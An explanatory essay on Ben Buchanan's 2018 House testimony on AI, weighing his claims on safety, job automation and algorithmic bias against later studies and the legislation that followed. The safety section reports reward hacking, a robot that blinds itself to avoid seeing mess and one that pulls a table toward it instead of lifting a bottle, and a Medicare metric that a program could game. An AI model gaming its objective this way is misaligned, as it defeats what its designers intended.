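Buchanan defines AI safety as keeping systems aligned with their designers' original interests and preventing unanticipated threats. This definition fits accidents well but is less suited to cases where a system harms other people while doing exactly what its designers want, since the designers may have expected the harm.

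Buchanan thinks the danger from AI is usually subtler than in the *Terminator* films, but he warned in his spoken remarks that it is still severe. These views are compatible because a system that does not hate people can still harm them while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

He illustrated this only with a footnote, to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their example:

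- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess shuts off its own vision.
- **Limited supervision.** The robot cannot ask its owner about every object, so it has to work out from a few answers what is trash.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
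- **Unfamiliar conditions.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Near the end of the hearing, Clark told the members about a real robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle. OpenAI expected it to pick the bottle up, but it learned to pull the table toward itself. The case is closest to reward hacking, because the robot met the goal OpenAI gave it but not the one OpenAI intended.

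Earlier, Clark had shown how easily people can set such a goal. Hurd asked how to judge a competition to reduce Medicare overpayments, and Clark suggested measuring how long the system took to process each person. A program that immediately approved every claim would do very well on that measure but increase overpayments. Clark was thinking aloud, though, and he did advise Hurd to analyze the goal before setting it.

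Buchanan wrote that researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of AI safety and security, and that the United States should lead the work. He did not propose a budget or name an agency to do it. Other governments have since taken up this work too. Souly and several colleagues on the poisoning study, for example, worked at Britain's AI Security Institute.

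## Jobs, bias and the subcommittee's report

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Buchanan wrote that his main economic worry was the speed of change, and that some research already supported this worry. An Oxford study suggested that machines could threaten 47 percent of jobs, and a McKinsey analysis estimated 30 percent. Other work suggested that new jobs had not replaced those lost to automation, although economic theory predicted that they would.

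These findings measure different things, and only the last is about jobs that people actually lost.

### Where the 47 percent comes from

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which American jobs computers might be able to do. They studied 702 occupations, employing 138 million people, using O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and labeled each by hand, with a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

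To rate the rest, they picked nine O*NET measures of things that machines did badly. Three concern working with the hands, such as finger dexterity and working in cramped spaces. Two concern creativity, and four concern social skills such as negotiation and caring for others. A program learned from the 70 labeled occupations how these measures went together with the labels, much as the spam filter in Buchanan's primer learned from labeled emails. It then gave every occupation a score, f, and turned the score into a probability:

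probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70 percent. Those occupations employed 47 percent of the workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 percent worked in medium-risk occupations and 33 percent in low-risk ones.

They checked the method 100 times, each time training the program on half of the labeled occupations and testing it on the other half. About nine times out of ten, the program scored an occupation they had labeled automatable above one they had labeled not automatable. This shows their labels were consistent but doesn't show they were right.

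Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs companies would actually automate. They left out wages, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs, and gave the timeframe only as "perhaps a decade or two". Buchanan's wording, that machines "could" threaten these jobs, was therefore fair. But the 47 percent figure is weak support for his worry about speed, because Frey and Osborne did not predict how long the remaining technical obstacles would last.

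### The 30 percent and the 14 percent

Buchanan presented the McKinsey figure as a lower estimate of the same thing, but McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) is about work activities, and most jobs consist of several. Across 46 countries, its scenarios for 2030 ranged from almost no displaced work to about a third, with 15 percent in the middle. Buchanan's 30 percent is near the top of that range. In the middle scenario of *A new future of work*, the institute's later update for Europe and the United States, automation takes over up to 30 percent of hours worked by 2030, partly because of generative AI.

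A month before the hearing, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a much lower estimate than Oxford's. In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) built on Frey and Osborne's expert assessment but applied it to individual jobs, using a survey of adults in 32 countries. They found that 14 percent of jobs had a probability of automation above 70 percent. According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), that was about 66 million workers across the 32 countries, roughly as many as Frey and Osborne had counted in the United States alone. Another 32 percent of jobs had a probability between 50 and 70 percent, so those jobs might change greatly even if they survived.

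The two studies differ mainly in how they treat people with the same job title. One sales clerk may only run the till, while another also trains new staff and deals with angry customers. Frey and Osborne gave both the same probability of automation, but the OECD method can give the second clerk a lower one. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn had already argued in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016) that rating whole occupations could exaggerate the risk, and their task-based estimate was 9 percent. The OECD figure for the United States was about 10 percent, according to Dice's *Maybe Automation Won't Kill as Many Jobs as We Think* (2018), so the choice of countries does not explain the gap with the Oxford estimate.

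The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares the 14 percent estimate with what happened between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI came into wide use. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. The ratings therefore helped predict which kinds of work would grow more slowly, but most of the riskier occupations still gained workers. Food preparation assistants, the group with the highest risk, had the second-fastest growth of all 38 groups.

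### Industrial robots

Buchanan's best evidence of actual job losses came from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. They compared US commuting zones (areas where most people both live and work) that had many jobs in industries installing robots, such as carmaking, with zones that had few.

The version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* that Buchanan cited estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The version published in 2020 gives 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42 percent for wages. MIT's Sloan business school put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

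The most exposed zones had not followed a different trend before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo also separated the effect of robots from the effects of offshoring and of imports from China and Mexico. But most industrial robots of the period repeated programmed movements, so the results are only indirect evidence about systems that learn from data.

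In his prepared statement, Buchanan called the lack of replacement jobs "a worrying trend". He was more careful in his spoken testimony, telling members that replacement did not immediately happen "at least in that one instance", according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. The spoken version fits the evidence better, because only one of the two Acemoglu and Restrepo papers in his footnote, the robot study, measures what happened to workers. The other is a theoretical model in which automation can also encourage companies to create new tasks for people.

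Later in the hearing, Clark told Kelly that he had no good economic model of what happens when a new industrial robot arrives in a manufacturing region. Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated something very close to that. *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives an average drop of 5.6 workers in the local labor market for each new robot. Buchanan had mentioned the study in his opening remarks, but nobody returned to it.

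### AI and employment since ChatGPT

Kelly asked Buchanan which jobs AI would threaten first. He named repetitive work, including work that takes "intellectual fire power". In the longer term, he thought self-driving cars might replace taxi drivers and reduce the number of cars people need, which would hurt carmakers and then their suppliers.

The clearest sign of an early effect comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their employment had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to do tasks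 for them rather than to help them.

Customer service fits Buchanan's prediction about repetitive work fairly well. Software development is harder to reconcile with the older studies, because Frey and Osborne gave application developers only about a 4 percent chance of automation. They assumed that originality would protect such jobs for decades.

Other researchers found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent on either. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared.

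These results can all be true, because a company that stops hiring beginners changes the prospects of people in their early twenties long before it changes national totals or the pay of its existing staff. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks on their own. The payroll study is a reason to take Buchanan's worry seriously, but it covers a small part of the workforce and cannot fully separate AI from other causes, such as technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic.

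### Technical education as a remedy

Buchanan's remedy was more technical education. He wrote that schools often taught computing and statistics badly or not at all. He praised free online courses but wanted governments and schools to do more. He pointed to China's investment in education and research and wrote that "we must do the same".

He gave no figures for China's spending and no evidence that it was working. The comparison also concerns national competition, which a country can win while many of its workers lose their jobs. A 55-year-old taxi driver is unlikely to become a machine learning engineer. The young people whose employment fell in the 2025 payroll study included software developers, who already had the kind of training he recommended.

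Online courses have been disappointing as a large-scale remedy. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found that only about 3 percent of participants in Harvard's and MIT's courses finished them in 2017–18. Shapiro's suggestions at the hearing were better suited to people who had lost jobs: copy retraining programs that had already worked, expand apprenticeships, and perhaps help people move to places with vacancies.

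### Bias and explanation

When Hurd asked how to detect bias in an algorithm, Buchanan replied that in many cases nobody was looking. He also thought people had to define bias before they could detect it, and suggested starting with how a system's results differ between groups.

His main example shows why the definition matters. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that some courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

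Both statements can be true of the same program. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 60 percent of the people who reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. It flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in the second, 8 of them wrongly. Among those who never reoffend, it wrongly flags 40 percent of the first group (20 of 50) and 10 percent of the second (8 of 80). Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, because more data will not settle the question.

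Hurd then proposed a first rule for AI, that people should be able to see how an algorithm reached its decision. Buchanan liked the aim but warned that explainable systems are often less effective. He said a patient might not care how a program found cancer as long as it was very good at finding it. Issa, who had just played the members a recording of the computer HAL 9000 from the film *2001*, objected that judging a system only by its outcomes was not acceptable.

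Buchanan was much stricter about criminal sentencing. He told Hurd that machine learning can act as "money laundering for bias", because it turns prejudiced data into an answer that looks impartial. Companies often keep sentencing software secret, and he said using closed systems to sentence people should cause "extreme concern".

His cancer example does not weaken this view, because the courts seem to gain very little from secrecy. Three months before the hearing, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, with each right roughly two-thirds of the time.

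### What the subcommittee took from him

In September 2018, Hurd and Kelly published *Rise of the Machines*, the subcommittee's 15-page report on what they had learned from the three hearings. It cites Buchanan in five footnotes: one on cybersecurity, one on jobs and three on privacy.

The cybersecurity citation changes Buchanan's meaning. He had said it was uncertain whether automation would give a decisive advantage to hackers or to defenders. Hurd and Kelly cited him for a warning that the United States must not lose "any decisive cybersecurity advantage to other nation-states". Buchanan was comparing attack with defense, and a country does both. If AI favors attackers, for example, the United States could have the best hackers in the world and still be easier to attack than before.

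They cited him for the concern that automation could cause short-term job losses, which is close to what he told Kelly. They then set the 47 percent beside the OECD's 14 percent and a Deloitte study of 140 years of British census data, which found that new technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. They left out the robot study, although it was the only evidence he gave that measured actual losses. Their summary leaves open whether AI's effect on the workforce will be positive, negative or neutral.

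Two of the three privacy citations are accurate, and one of those quotes his prepared statement on theft, misuse and secondary use. In the third, Hurd and Kelly credited him with testifying that companies need to adopt "more stringent safeguards". Those words come from Kelly, who asked how Congress could encourage companies to adopt them. Buchanan answered that he would start by measuring how American companies store, secure and process data on Americans. He clearly wanted better safeguards, so the citation is fair to his general view. But it replaces the one specific step he proposed, and the recommendations include no such survey of companies. Differential privacy and on-device processing, which he had explained at Kelly's request, are missing too.

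The subcommittee's report also omits Buchanan's call for research into AI safety. Hurd and Kelly wanted an agreed standard for measuring the "safety and security" of AI products before any new regulation, and they asked for more research money in general, but none for AI safety in particular. Their section on malicious use covers people who attack AI systems or use them to do harm, but not accidents like the one with OpenAI's robot.

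Their main recommendations were:

- a steady increase in federal spending on research and development
- more education and retraining, including AI skills for federal employees
- a review by federal agencies of how existing privacy law applies to AI
- algorithms that people can inspect, wherever government uses AI for important decisions about individuals
- a check of existing rules before anyone writes new ones
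- public access to government data that is not sensitive, through the OPEN Government Data Act
- national competitions like DARPA's.

The recommendation on inspectable algorithms is close to what Buchanan said about sentencing, and Hurd and Kelly described the same ProPublica investigation. But they credited the idea of inspection to Charles Isbell, who had testified in February.

The subcommittee's report also counted six hearings that Congress had held on AI: three by the subcommittee itself, two in the Senate Commerce Committee in 2016 and 2017, and one in the House Science Committee in June 2018. It called for every committee to examine AI within its own area, which is similar to Buchanan's closing advice, although it did not cite him for it.

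### Later legislation

Congress soon acted on several of these subjects. The OPEN Government Data Act became law in January 2019, but the House had passed it in 2017, before the hearings began.

In September 2020 Hurd and Kelly introduced a nonbinding resolution on the principles of a national AI strategy, and the House adopted it that December. The resolution resembles Shapiro's advice more than Buchanan's, because Shapiro had suggested at the hearing that Congress formally declare national goals for AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, had helped Hurd and Kelly prepare the strategy behind the resolution, partly with CSET, Buchanan's employer at the time. This connection does not show that Buchanan's testimony shaped the resolution.

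The AI in Government Act became law the same month as part of a large spending bill. It created a center in the General Services Administration to help agencies adopt AI, and required guidance for agencies on reducing bias. It also required the government's personnel office to identify which AI skills federal employees need.

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. It set up a White House office to coordinate AI research and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in 2023. NIST's work under the act includes making AI systems safe and able to withstand hostile inputs, two subjects Buchanan had called neglected.

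These laws overlap with the subcommittee's recommendations, but that is poor evidence of influence, because other members of Congress sponsored them and many companies, researchers and officials were asking for similar measures. The five footnotes are the only direct sign of Buchanan's testimony in this later work.

### Important but not yet urgent

Hurd ended by asking each witness what Congress should do about AI. Buchanan said he saw it as an academic's job to think about topics that "are important but are not urgent", and that many committees should do the same. He said some of the most important subjects in AI would never seem urgent in a given week or month but would still arrive very quickly.

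By December 2026 Congress was treating the subject as urgent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

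The proposals go much further than Hurd and Kelly did in 2018, when they wanted the government to look first at the rules it already had. They also deal directly with AI safety, the part of Buchanan's testimony that the subcommittee's report left out. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it that December, they would have begun in mid-2028, ten years after Buchanan testified.
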